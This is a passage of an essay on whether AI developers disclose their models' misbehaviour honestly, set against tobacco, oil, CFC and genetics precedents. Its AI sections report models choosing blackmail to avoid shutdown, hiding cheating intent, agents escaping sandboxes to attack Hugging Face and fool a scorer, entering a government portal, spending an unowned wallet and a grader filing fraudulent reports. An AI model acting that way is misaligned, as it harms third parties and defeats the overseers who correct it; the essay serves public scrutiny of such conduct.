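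To compare substitutes with nicotine, DeNoble's team first had to measure how rewarding nicotine was. They put each rat in a chamber with two levers, one that pumped nicotine into the rat's vein and one that did nothing. If the rats kept pressing the nicotine lever more often than the other, nicotine was what psychologists call a reinforcer. Earlier experimenters had used food to encourage their rats, so nobody could be sure that nicotine alone kept them pressing. DeNoble's team got rats to press the lever without food by delivering each dose in three or four seconds instead of 11 to 13.

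The rats pressed for nicotine, and when the researchers made each dose smaller, the rats pressed more often. Rats then given mecamylamine, which blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, did not dose themselves, but rats given hexamethonium, which blocks its effects only outside the brain, continued to. Nicotine was a weaker reinforcer than cocaine, but so is alcohol in rats. DeNoble had told managers in memos that such a result does not by itself prove addiction, though it is one hallmark of a drug that people may abuse.

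Philip Morris at first gave DeNoble permission to publish his research. *Psychopharmacology* accepted the paper after peer review and scheduled it for September 1983, but in July his managers told him to withdraw it. They also stopped him from presenting the work at a conference. By then he had briefed executives in New York, where one asked why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever", and company lawyers had spent months copying the laboratory's documents. In November the president of Philip Morris USA came to watch the rats and asked whether their behavior meant that nicotine was addictive, but a company lawyer told DeNoble not to answer.

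On 5 April 1984 DeNoble's manager praised his work, then told him to switch off the equipment and kill the animals. The reason given was that the research conflicted with the industry's position in litigation. In 1985 DeNoble asked for permission to publish, and the company refused. He submitted the rat paper anyway in 1986, but withdrew it a second time after a company lawyer threatened him with action. No journal had published it by the time he testified.

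The head of the Food and Drug Administration made the study public at a congressional hearing in 1994, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). Philip Morris executives replied that they had not censored DeNoble's research in general and that some of his nicotine studies had been published, the Deseret News reported. Some had been, but this does not help the company much. DeNoble testified that managers encouraged him to publish only one study, which found that rats behaved normally after researchers took their nicotine away. An internal memo described this result as the most important "for PM and the industry", because it suggested that nicotine did not cause physical dependence.

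DeNoble was testifying against his former employer, Philip Morris, but the company's own memos and letters support much of his account. Philip Morris was willing to publish one of his results that helped its case but withheld another that hurt it, so how much research a company publishes is a poor measure of its candour.

### Experiments on the developers' own models

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is the best-known study of misalignment published by an AI developer. The researchers gave each model control of an email account at a fictional company. The model read emails revealing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It could accept the shutdown or threaten to expose him.

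Anthropic's own model, Claude Opus 4, chose blackmail 96% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 95% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 80% and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 79%. VentureBeat reports rates of 65 to 96% for leading models that faced both a goal conflict and the threat of replacement. Some models wrote about the ethical problem in their reasoning and still chose blackmail. Grok 3 Beta, from xAI, wrote that the plan was "risky and unethical" but possibly the most effective one.

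These results embarrassed Anthropic, whose model had the highest rate of those four. But they embarrassed its rivals almost as much and supported what the company had long said about AI in general, so publishing them was easier for Anthropic than publishing the rat study would have been for Philip Morris.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a study the company ran with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. Since nobody can observe an agenda directly, the researchers counted "covert actions", which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. They found covert actions in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

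The researchers then trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of principles against deception and reason about them before acting. They tested the models on 26 evaluations with more than 180 simulated environments. Different researchers had built these independently so that the models could not just learn the test. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

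OpenAI explained why this thirtyfold improvement might overstate what the training achieved. A model that has learned to hide its scheming better looks the same from outside as one that has stopped. The trained models were also more likely to recognise that they were being tested. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed thoughts about testing from a model's reasoning, and decreased when they added them. In conversations that resembled real use of ChatGPT, which OpenAI measured by another method, the training cut deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%.

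In March 2025, OpenAI published an example of a model learning to hide its intentions. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, by Baker and colleagues, describes training a model on coding tasks and penalising it when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The model largely stopped stating such plans, but it kept cheating and hid its intent. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have greatly overestimated how much the model had improved.

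Baker and colleagues advised developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning, because they could lose a way of catching misbehaviour. The warning is useful to OpenAI's competitors, who could make the same mistake without noticing.

Anthropic also publishes assessments of how dangerous its models are. In a 186-page assessment released on 14 August 2026, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also disclosed an internal system called Model 2 that it has no plans to release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes it as more capable than Claude Mythos 5, then the company's strongest announced model.

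The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and Anthropic has become less sure of some of them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review written for security specialists, reports that the company kept its rating for automated AI research at "low", but with less confidence than before. Its best tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between strong models.

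The Next Web argued that the most serious admission was about biological weapons. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build them. For eleven months, until April 2026, the filters did not run on conversations with contractors, and the company did not notice. The failure was human and did not involve a model's aims. No outsider seems to have known, and Anthropic could probably have fixed the gap without disclosing it.

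### The attack on Hugging Face

All the misbehaviour in the blackmail and scheming experiments happened in simulations, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked a real company. OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym on several models, with fewer safeguards than it puts on its products. It had meant the agents to work separately and offline, but they found ways to message one another and get online, then broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

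OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study what the agents had done and why. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board over seven days and that 700 of them joined the attack. Before this report, the public had heard of one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

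The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Press accounts had usually explained the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test, but within hours of finding one another the agents had already worked out how to produce answers to any task. They thought the scorer might reject an answer that they had got by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not, in fact, check how an agent had reached its answer, so the attack did not improve their scores.

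Difficult tasks seem to have made the behaviour worse. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with very large reasoning budgets were the most persistent. Some agents noticed that they were going too far. One wrote that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" but then weighed this against its goal. Another paused because it thought it should not harm real systems, but a fellow agent told it to go ahead and gave it a deadline of six minutes.

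OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible when Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, as a customer, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether its own data were affected. It traced the attack to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that the company's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and getting forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what that meant.

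OpenAI might not have been able to hide its part in the break-in for long, because Hugging Face was already investigating. OpenAI had more choice about whether to publish the transcripts. Without them, outsiders would have known about the break-in but very little about why the agents did it.

### OpenAI's list of incidents

OpenAI made its next disclosure only after others had reported its agents' behaviour. On 4 September 2026, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it had not disclosed the episode. It promised rules for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

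OpenAI published six reports under the new rules on 16 September. They described attempts to conceal mistakes, invent data and act without permission, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. The rules cover unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, both during development and after release.

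By 16 October the list had grown to 19 cases, the earliest from January and the latest from 6 October. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, found that most had happened in May or June and that OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them only months later. OpenAI rated two of the four newest cases "critical". In one, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. The model's reasoning included the question of whether this was ethical, but it continued.

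In another case, a model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it. It reasoned that the owner had effectively abandoned the funds. In the case from 6 October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports about its findings. This is awkward for OpenAI, which relies on AI graders. In the hospital case, too, an AI grader had failed to flag the behaviour consistently.

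### Are the tests too artificial?

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes human language. Ape researchers reported striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee that signed "water" and "bird" when it saw a swan, but later analysis suggested that the animals were often imitating their trainers. The paper argues that work on scheming has similar faults: researchers rely on anecdotes, often omit control conditions, have no clear theory of what scheming is, and describe a model's output as if it expressed human intentions.

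Their objection applies most clearly to the blackmail study. Its researchers wrote a story in which an executive's secret was almost the only thing that could save the model, and language models are trained on many stories in which somebody would use such a secret. The 96% blackmail rate is therefore weak evidence of how often Claude would blackmail anyone in a real workplace. Anthropic wrote that it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use.

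But the blackmail disappeared in a control condition that removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, so the models were not simply using any secret they came across. Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was a test. It chose blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested. OpenAI and Apollo found the same tendency when they edited their models' reasoning. An obviously artificial test may therefore make a model look safer than it is.

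The incidents of 2026 are better evidence than any of these experiments that agents will take harmful actions that nobody scripted. OpenAI's researchers did not plant a temptation to attack Hugging Face. METR had also documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic had reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder.

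The incidents are weaker evidence of scheming. The investigators found that the agents, which were trying to satisfy an automatic scorer, only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to collect information for the others, which is nearly the opposite of blackmailing an executive to avoid a shutdown.

Most of the evidence fits a more ordinary explanation, that training may have rewarded cheating. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, argued that when a scoring program fails to detect cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely next time. OpenAI found signs of this in its own records. During a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, complex forms of cheating became more common, and the training reinforced them.

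So Summerfield and colleagues are right to be wary of words such as "scheming", and the attack on Hugging Face can be explained without assuming a secret agenda. That doesn't make it less serious for Hugging Face. The conditions of the attack were unusual, with weak safeguards, huge reasoning budgets and possibly unsolvable tasks, but OpenAI created them in the ordinary course of its research.

### Do companies choose what to reveal?

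An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics on 18 June 2026. OpenAI did not notify the government until 10 September, when it sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox, where nobody read it until the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Earlier in September, Altman had met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, who said Altman had not mentioned the breach.

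Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent had reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long" to tell his government, according to Kobie (2026) in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*.

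OpenAI was unaware of the breach for most of those 84 days. It discovered the breach in mid-August while reviewing old training activity after the Hugging Face attack. It then waited nearly four weeks to finish investigating first, and later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The government was also slow. Services Australia, which is responsible for the portal, notified the country's cyber intelligence agency four days after reading the email and did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September.

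The dates of three incidents show how much of each delay came from poor monitoring and how much from a decision to wait.

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI found out | When it told the victim or the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Peak from 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | Mid-August | 10 September |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | Mid-October |

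OpenAI responded publicly fastest when the victim had already announced the attack. In the other two cases, it took weeks to disclose what it knew. That pattern would be unsurprising in any company whose lawyers review its disclosures, but it means the public depends on the developer's timetable when no outsider has noticed anything. The wiki episode reflects worse on OpenAI because the company disclosed it only after outsiders had published their findings.

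A developer can also limit what independent investigators examine. METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI, but their agreement with the company restricted them to studying the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. They could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in or the quality of the company's own investigation. Nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. OpenAI's report also omitted the prompt its researchers had given the agents.

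Anthropic has also left questions open. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three security incidents. In a follow-up letter, the office of Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered questions about which models and dates the review covered, or whether these were the only incidents. Casar also wanted to know how one model had tried to obtain funds and how close it had come to succeeding.

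Some gaps are easier to justify. Anthropic (2025) said it had redacted its pilot risk report where the text could help people misuse AI or would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. METR and an internal review team read the full version and commented on the redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions five passages that METR had read but Anthropic left out of the public report of February 2026. This arrangement allows at least one outside organisation to object if a company labels an embarrassing fact a commercial secret.

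A reader of the August 2026 report has to take more on trust. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi wrote that he had expected mistakes at least as bad as those the report disclosed, but had not expected Anthropic to admit to all of them. He thought better of the company afterwards, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

AI developers compare fairly well with Philip Morris. They have published damaging results as well as reassuring ones, and within weeks or months rather than leaving Congress to reveal them a decade later. The comparison is least favorable to them on the treatment of staff. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI fired the three in October 2026 for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information; they accused the company of putting its interests before safety,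 and one said his managers had objected to how he communicated with METR.

### What disclosure has cost

The clearest consequence so far is legal. In mid-October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected that it might face significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

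OpenAI has also had to apologise to Australia, whose government said it would investigate whether the company had broken the law. Both companies have had to answer questions from Congress.

The harm developers suffered from disclosing incidents is hard to separate from the harm they suffered from the incidents themselves. Hugging Face would have complained about the break-in whether or not OpenAI admitted it, and a regulator that uncovered a concealed attack would probably have been harsher. But Anthropic voluntarily disclosed the gap in its biological weapons filters, and OpenAI reported several incidents that no victim had noticed. Those admissions gave regulators and plaintiffs information they might not otherwise have had.

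Litigation could make AI developers' later disclosures less frank. Philip Morris let DeNoble submit his paper in January 1983, and its managers told him to expand the laboratory as late as January 1984. By his account, they closed it because the results conflicted with what the industry was saying in court. AI developers published most of their evidence before they faced much litigation over it, and their lawyers now have a stronger reason to review the next risk report before publication.

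## Have other industries warned about their own products?

Oil and tobacco companies acknowledged the dangers of their products before AI developers did, and went on selling them. Shell and BP warned the public about climate change in the 1990s, while describing the science as unproven, and the largest American cigarette maker eventually agreed that smoking causes lung cancer. Kayser-Bril, who calls AI executives' warnings of catastrophe a "radically new strategy", writes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of an accident or its likely size. He may be right about nuclear power.

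### The warning on the cigarette packet

American cigarette packets have carried a health warning since 1 January 1966. The government required the warning, and manufacturers continued to deny the danger for decades afterwards, but the warning proved useful to them.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992) recounts the legal history of cigarette warnings. After the Surgeon General's report of 1964, the Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule requiring every cigarette packet and advertisement to disclose that smoking is dangerous and may cause death from cancer. Congress asked for a delay, then passed a milder law in July 1965. Packets had to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", and no authority could require any other health statement on packets or any health statement in advertisements. In 1969 Congress changed "may be hazardous"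 to "is dangerous" and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television. It also barred states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising of properly labelled cigarettes.

Rose Cipollone, who had smoked since 1942, sued three cigarette manufacturers in 1983 and died of lung cancer the next year. The jury found that one of them, Liggett, should have warned its customers before 1966 and had broken promises about safety that it made in its advertising. But it held Cipollone 80% responsible, because she had voluntarily and unreasonably exposed herself to a known danger. It awarded nothing to her estate and $400,000 to her husband for the broken promises. An appeals court sent the case back for a new trial, and the family dropped it without collecting any money.

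The Supreme Court then had to decide which claims the labelling laws barred. Seven justices agreed that the 1965 law did not stop smokers from suing for damages, but the wider wording of the 1969 law did bar some claims. Four justices concluded that smokers could not sue manufacturers for failing to put more or clearer warnings in advertisements after 1969. Two others would have barred every claim. The label therefore protected manufacturers from claims that they had warned too little, but smokers could still sue over broken promises, deliberate lies and conspiracy to hide the facts.

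The manufacturers may not have planned this. They had been fighting lawsuits since the 1950s, but the Court observed that this seemed to be the first case in which they had used the labelling law as a defence. British companies were more calculating. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document for a major British tobacco company, which showed that the companies knew voluntary agreements, such as one on packet labels, did not work. They promoted these agreements anyway to prevent binding rules and gain credibility with governments.

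### Philip Morris changes its position

Cigarette makers had a legal reason to deny that nicotine was addictive. A Tobacco Institute memo called addiction "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have", because a company cannot defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018) uses 153 internal documents to trace how Philip Morris stopped denying that nicotine was addictive.

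In 1998 Philip Morris and three other companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years. The next year, several weeks after the federal government filed its racketeering suit, Philip Morris wrote on its website that smoking is addictive "as that term is most commonly used today". The website also mentioned an "overwhelming medical and scientific consensus" that smoking causes disease, but CBS News' *Philip Morris Smoke Defectors* noted that the company did not say it agreed. Philip Morris accepted the evidence only in October 2000, after criticism.

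Philip Morris executives expected two legal benefits from warning about smoking. Smokers who sued in future would find it harder to win if the company had told everyone about the danger. The racketeering law also applied only if fraud was likely to continue, so the company argued in court that its frank new website made further fraud impossible. Judge Kessler still found the company liable. Philip Morris also spent $250 million on advertising to repair its reputation, and in 2001 it announced that it would change its name to Altria.

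The admission was also risky. The Christian Science Monitor's *A cigarettemaker's admission* pointed out at the time that opposing lawyers could now quote the company's own website and that Congress might feel encouraged to regulate.

Some people inside Philip Morris did not fully believe the company's public admission about addiction. An internal paper of 1996 concluded that calling nicotine addictive might be good for public health but did not look like good science. A group of company pharmacologists and psychologists, which first met in 2000, preferred the term "smoking behavior" and thought that stress, friends and habit mattered as much as nicotine. Elias and colleagues consider this broader view of addiction close to that of many independent researchers. So the company's public statement was simpler than the private opinion and was made largely for legal reasons, but it was accurate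 enough to help smokers.

Philip Morris also began asking for regulation. It supported a bill to let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate tobacco. The bill passed the Senate in 2004 and the House in 2008, and both chambers agreed on it in 2009. Under the bill, the FDA could limit harmful ingredients, forbid the word "light", require larger warnings and review new products before sale, but it could not ban nicotine altogether. The Los Angeles Times article *FDA could get new control over tobacco* reported that Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, endorsed the bill and other manufacturers opposed it.

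The rivals complained that the bill would create a regulatory moat, meaning rules that burden competitors more than the established company that asked for them. Philip Morris had about 51% of the American market and Reynolds, its nearest competitor, had about 28%, according to Investor's Business Daily. If nobody can advertise freely or launch new brands easily, customers tend to stay with the brand they know. Oneindia (2007) reported that opponents called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". In Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*, a spokesman for R.J. Reynolds called it the most anti-competitive bill in decades, and an Altria lawyer said that supporting it would strengthen Philip Morris's reputation as "the most responsible" cigarette manufacturer.

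Some health researchers were also suspicious. According to UCSF (2005), Philip Morris's market research had found that 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe. *Compromise or Capitulation?*, a critique of the finished law, objected that it stopped states from setting their own product standards and gave companies many grounds to sue. Cigarette companies did sue over the picture warnings the FDA proposed in 2011. A court struck those down in 2012, and manufacturers were still delaying a second set a decade later, according to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*.

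Yet the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which had fought the industry for years, supported the law as the biggest change ever in federal tobacco policy. Philip Morris's motive does not show that the campaigners were wrong, because a rule can protect both the market leader and the public. How much it protects each depends on its details.

### Shell and BP on climate change

The oil companies' warnings are more like those of AI developers because they came before the worst of the harm. In 1991 Shell made "Climate of Concern", a 28-minute film for the public, particularly schools and universities. It described floods, famines and climate refugees. The narrator acknowledged that global warming was not yet certain, but said many people thought "to wait for final proof would be irresponsible".

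The climate scientist Tom Wigley, whose research unit had helped Shell with the film, said in 2017 that its projections stood up "pretty well", but that Shell's actions since the film had "absolutely not" been consistent with it. According to a Guardian investigation republished by Grist, Shell put billions of dollars into tar sands, an especially polluting source of oil, and explored for more oil in the Arctic. Shell belonged until 1998 to the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that fought climate policy, and by one estimate Shell spent $22 million in 2015 on lobbying against such policies. Shell replied that its position on climate change was well known and that it had called for governments to put a price on carbon.

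It is hard to see what Shell gained from the film. Journalists rediscovered it only 26 years later, so it can't have done much for the company's reputation in the meantime. The film also didn't commit Shell to anything.

BP's chief executive, John Browne, warned about climate change in a speech at Stanford University on 19 May 1997. He said the time to consider climate policy was "when the possibility cannot be discounted", without waiting for conclusive proof. An unnamed person in the oil industry responded, "He's out of the church", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oil Executive Breaks With Industry*.

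In *Climate Change Speech*, Browne (1997) said that BP's own operations, including its chemical plants, released about 9 million tonnes of carbon a year, and that the fuel its customers burned brought the total to about 95 million tonnes. His main promise was to control BP's own emissions, so it covered less than a tenth of that total. He rejected drastic cuts in fossil fuels as "surely wrong" and expected the growing demand for oil to be very profitable. He also promised to expand BP's solar business, but said that alternative energy was "additional" to oil and gas, not a replacement for them.

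BP kept the promise about its own emissions. It reached its first targets eight years early, according to Environmental Defense's *BP Unveils Broad New Initiative To Cut Greenhouse Gases*, though the group was working with BP on the programme. BP also gained influence, which its leaders had wanted. In *Former BP Head Reflects on His Call for Climate Action* (Murray, 2022), Browne recalled that they thought the risk was real and also wanted to be "at the table when people were talking about our future". He said he would probably have welcomed more regulation in 1997, because a company can do only so much alone, and directors who go further than the law requires may face complaints that they are neglecting shareholders. He added that if the big Western oil companies shut down, OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, would produce the oil instead. AI developers give much the same reason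 for not stopping on their own.

### Comparing oil companies' words with their spending

A speech and a film are only anecdotes. Li, Trencher and Asuka (2022), in *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell*, made a systematic comparison covering 2009 to 2020. They measured three things for each company:

- **Words.** They counted 39 terms, such as "climate", "transition" and "low-carbon", in the annual reports and divided by the length of each report.
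- **Pledges and actions.** They scored each company every year on 25 indicators, 14 for pledges and disclosures and 11 for concrete actions. A company got +1 for a step towards clean energy, −1 for a step away from it and 0 if there was no evidence of either.
- **Money.** They collected figures on capital spending, earnings, production, reserves and sales.

The oil companies' mentions of climate change increased a great deal. BP used climate change terms 22 times in its 2009 report and 326 times in 2020. The companies also made more pledges, especially BP and Shell after 2016, but actions lagged behind pledges at all four companies in most years. Chevron and ExxonMobil never scored above zero for actions.

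Some of the companies' actions contradicted their pledges. BP promised in its 2019 report to shift investment away from fossil fuels, but added 58,000 square kilometres of new exploration area that year. Shell promised to spend $1–2 billion a year on renewables from 2018 to 2020, but disclosed a figure only for 2020, when it spent $0.9 billion.

Between 2010 and late 2018, BP put a little over 2% of its capital spending into clean energy, Shell 1.33%, and the two American companies about 0.2% each. BP had the most renewable generating capacity of the four, about as much as two large gas-fired power stations. Li and colleagues concluded that no company was making the transition to clean energy and that accusations of greenwashing were well founded.

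The study relies on the researchers' judgment of what counted as a pledge or an action. Its spending figures come from outside databases that stop in 2018 or 2019, because the companies did not publish their clean energy spending consistently. ExxonMobil usually published only a summary report, which distorts its word counts. But the gap between 2% of spending and the talk of transformation is too wide for these problems to explain.

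BP and Shell, which acknowledged climate change most consistently, also spent at least five times as large a share on clean energy as the two companies that acknowledged it least. Either the warnings made some difference, or the managers who were willing to warn were also willing to spend. But only ExxonMobil's oil and gas production declined steadily, and Li and colleagues attribute that to the market.

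### DuPont's promise to stop

DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone, the gas that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. DuPont did not accept this, but in 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements that it was "prepared to stop production" should "reputable evidence show" that some of these chemicals harmed health by thinning the ozone layer. *Du Pont*, a hostile account of the company's strategy, reports that about two weeks later a trade magazine quoted the company's chairman calling the theory "a load of rubbish".

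The promise depended on evidence, much as some AI developers' safety commitments do, and DuPont decided for itself which evidence was good enough. Smith (1998), who studied the company's conduct from 1975 to 1995, found that it spent about $1 million a year on atmospheric science and, in the 1970s, $3–4 million a year looking for substitutes. In the early 1980s, new computer models suggested that Molina and Rowland had overstated the effect. DuPont stopped spending on substitutes and set out to become the cheapest American producer of CFCs. It also helped found an industry alliance and led the opposition to further controls.

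In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which suggested that the original theory might have understated the danger. DuPont endorsed worldwide limits in 1986, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve production. But when three senators reminded the company of its 1975 promise in February 1988, its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. On 24 March, after a scientific panel convened by NASA reported that the ozone layer had already thinned by 2.3%, he announced that DuPont would phase out the chemicals completely. He gave no date, according to *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* in the Los Angeles Times.

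The common explanation for the decision, that DuPont had a substitute ready to sell, is only partly true. Its best candidate for refrigerators was at least five years away and had not passed its safety tests, and another promising chemical, meant for cleaning electronics, had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals (Los Angeles Times, *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*). DuPont was taking a risk, but CFCs had become a low-profit product that any chemical company could make, and a treaty that forced every customer to switch would create a market for new, patented substitutes. Smith found that the company raised its research spending on substitutes to a normal level only in 1988, once the treaty had guaranteed that market. By 1993 it had invested more than $500 million in them.

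Stopping also cost DuPont little, since CFCs made up only 2% of its sales, but the company phased them out slowly. In 1988 it aimed to finish by the end of the century, and in 1991, after scientists found that ozone was disappearing faster than expected, it moved the date up to 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). By the mid-1990s it had cut production for sale by 75% from the 1986 level. It was still making CFCs in 1995 and said the American government had asked it to.

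One of the industry's customers acted much sooner. SC Johnson, which makes household sprays, says it removed CFCs from its aerosols in 1975 and advertised the change on its labels. It didn't manufacture the chemicals, so it could use their danger as a selling point.

### The geneticists who stopped first

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. They called the result recombinant DNA and usually put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some worried that an altered strain could escape from a laboratory and spread a cancer-causing gene or resistance to antibiotics, though nobody had shown that this could happen.

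In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. Berg had already postponed his own experiment with a monkey tumour virus. As far as anyone knows, no laboratory broke the moratorium.

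In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to decide what should replace the voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would require more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The scientists judged a few experiments too dangerous to do at all. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into rules for the research it funded. It relaxed the rules over the following years as experience suggested that the risks were smaller than first feared.

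The scientists had interests of their own. They were competing for discoveries, and by writing the rules themselves they helped keep Congress from writing stricter ones. Some money was involved too. In November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique, which two signers of the letter, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had developed, and in 1976 Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech. But in the summer of 1974 hardly anybody was selling a product made this way, and a pause delayed the signers' work by some months without taking away their income.

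### Why some warnings led to restraint

| Who warned or promised | Evidence at the time | What stopping would have cost | What they stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneticists, 1974 | A plausible fear | Months of research | Two kinds of experiment, for about seven months |
| DuPont, 1975 and 1988 | A disputed theory, then strong evidence | About 2% of sales | CFC production, in stages from 1988 |
| Shell, 1991, and BP, 1997 | Serious but unproven, by their own account | Most of their business | Some of BP's operating emissions |
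| Philip Morris, 1999–2000 | Settled for over thirty years | Its whole cigarette business | Its public denial |

The people who stopped had little to lose. This is a discouraging precedent for OpenAI and Anthropic, since AI models are nearly all they sell. But cost can't explain everything, because CFCs were a minor product for DuPont the whole time it resisted controls. Between 1975 and 1988, the evidence against CFCs became much stronger, a treaty bound DuPont's competitors, and customers who had to give up CFCs were going to need substitutes. With so few cases, nobody can say which of these changes mattered most.

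The geneticists also made a more precise request than any of the companies did. They listed the experiments to avoid, so any biologist could tell whether a colleague was complying. Outsiders couldn't check DuPont's promise in the same way because it depended on "reputable evidence", and when senators asked the company to keep that promise in February 1988, it refused.

People in other fields have also warned early, although AI developers have done so unusually early. Like the geneticists, AI developers spoke before any catastrophe and before anyone could prove one was coming. Shell and BP also spoke before they considered the case proved, but by then their industry was more than a century old and carbon dioxide was already building up in the air. Cigarette makers and DuPont had been selling their products for decades when scientists discovered the harm.

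Altman first warned about AI before OpenAI existed, so nobody can accuse him of discovering a danger in an established product and hiding it. But the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic set out to build something they already thought might be deadly, whereas the cigarette executives of 1953 were running companies whose product had turned out to be deadly.

An early warning is valuable mainly because restraint costs less before an industry has built its factories. Browne said in 2022 that if the oil industry had acted on his 1997 speech, the world would have built cleaner equipment from the start and would not now have to replace so much equipment before it wears out.

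## When does a warning from an interested party count as evidence?

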